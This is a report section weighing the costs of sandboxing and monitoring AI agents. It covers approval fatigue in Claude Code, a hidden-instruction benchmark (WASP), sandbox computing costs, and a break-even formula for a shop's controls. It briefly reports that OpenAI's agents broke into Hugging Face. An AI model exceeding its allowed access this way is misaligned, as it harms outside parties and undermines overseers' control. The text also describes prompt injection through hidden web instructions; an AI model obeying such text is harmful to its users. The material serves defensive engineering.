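Restrictions can also save work, because an agent inside a firm boundary needs less supervision. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, an effect called approval fatigue. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless, but in that case most of the interruptions achieved nothing.

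Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added the sandbox, which lets Claude Code write files in its workspace without asking. A developer who used to get 50 prompts a day would get eight and have more time to read each one. The figure doesn't show whether people judged the remaining prompts any better.

Experienced users seem to prefer letting the agent act and interrupting it when it goes wrong. They approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

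Restrictions can even help an agent finish its work when the text it processes is hostile. In WASP, a test on simulated websites with hidden instructions, an unprotected agent running GPT-4o completed 36.1% of its tasks on a copy of Reddit. PRUDENTIA completed 55.6% without asking for any approvals, because it kept the hidden instructions out of the planning model's input.

A stronger boundary can make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, and any failure during startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside. When startup fails, Claude can now still answer the user and help fix the fault. Anthropic judged that the change had little effect on security.

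### Computing costs and delayed work

Sandboxes can account for a large part of what an agent costs to run, and their share tends to be larger when the model is cheaper. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TideSand* on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna.

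These figures cover everything the agents' tools ran on, not just containment. An agent needs a processor to compile a program whether or not it runs inside a security boundary. A company can measure the boundary's own overhead only by running the same commands on the same machine with and without it. Maiti's figure for the delay that gVisor adds is an estimate of this kind.

Much of the sandbox cost also goes to idle capacity, because a typical sandbox reserves its processors and memory for the whole task, including the time the agent spends waiting for the model. TideSand lends this spare capacity to other sandboxes, and it handled 3.8 to 10 times as much work as a system with fixed reservations. Simpler ways of sharing can distort results, since an agent timing a program may get a slow reading when another sandbox is busy. TideSand avoids this by delaying tool calls until enough capacity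 is free.

The delays that restrictions cause can be a greater burden than spending on machines. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its research environments after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It first stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one. For two weeks, it also paused part of the training of models meant for release. On 18 August, its largest planned run of that type was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount.

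Containment caused only part of this delay, because OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring and gathering more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the changes as part of a broader tightening as models improve. The monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company that deploys a support agent won't face overhead on this scale. But OpenAI had to interrupt work that already depended on looser controls, and building the boundary first would probably have been less disruptive.

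### When the restrictions pay for themselves

Once a company knows what its restrictions cost, it can work out how likely a serious loss must be to justify them:

break-even chance = (tasks lost × value of each task) ÷ reduction in the worst loss

In the shop's paired runs, the restrictions cut successes from 80 to 74 per 100 tasks. If each success is worth $20, the restrictions cost $120 per 100 tasks. The daily refund cap reduces the worst four-hour loss by $238,000, from $240,000 to $2,000. Since 120 ÷ 238,000 is about 0.0005, the restrictions pay for themselves if the chance of such a loss is more than about 1 in 2,000 per 100 tasks. If the shop handles 1,000 tasks a week, that threshold is about one such loss every four years.

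If an employee can finish each of the six failed tasks for $8, the cost falls to $48 and the threshold to about 1 in 5,000. An engineer who spends an hour a week on the rules, at $100 an hour, adds $10 per 100 tasks. The paired runs were too small to measure the loss precisely. If the true loss is 12 tasks instead of six, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,000.

The shop should repeat the calculation for each control, because a combined total can hide a control that costs more than it saves. Suppose the refund cap causes only one of the six failures. It then costs $20 per 100 tasks and pays for itself if the chance of the loss it prevents is at least about 1 in 12,000 over those tasks. The other five failures come from a strict rule on outgoing messages, which protects customer records. The shop's daily cap already limits a theft to 500 records, worth $5,000 at $10 each, so the message rule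 pays for itself only if the chance of a theft is more than 1 in 50 per 100 tasks. If any theft would also cost $100,000 to investigate, that threshold falls to about 1 in 1,000. A less strict rule might be better because it would block fewer legitimate messages.

Nobody can yet say how likely these losses are for a typical company, because nobody knows how many agents have run without trouble. The shop therefore has to judge whether its own risk is clearly above or below the break-even point. If a $240,000 loss would put it out of business, it should keep the restrictions even when the risk is somewhat below that point, for the same reason people buy insurance.
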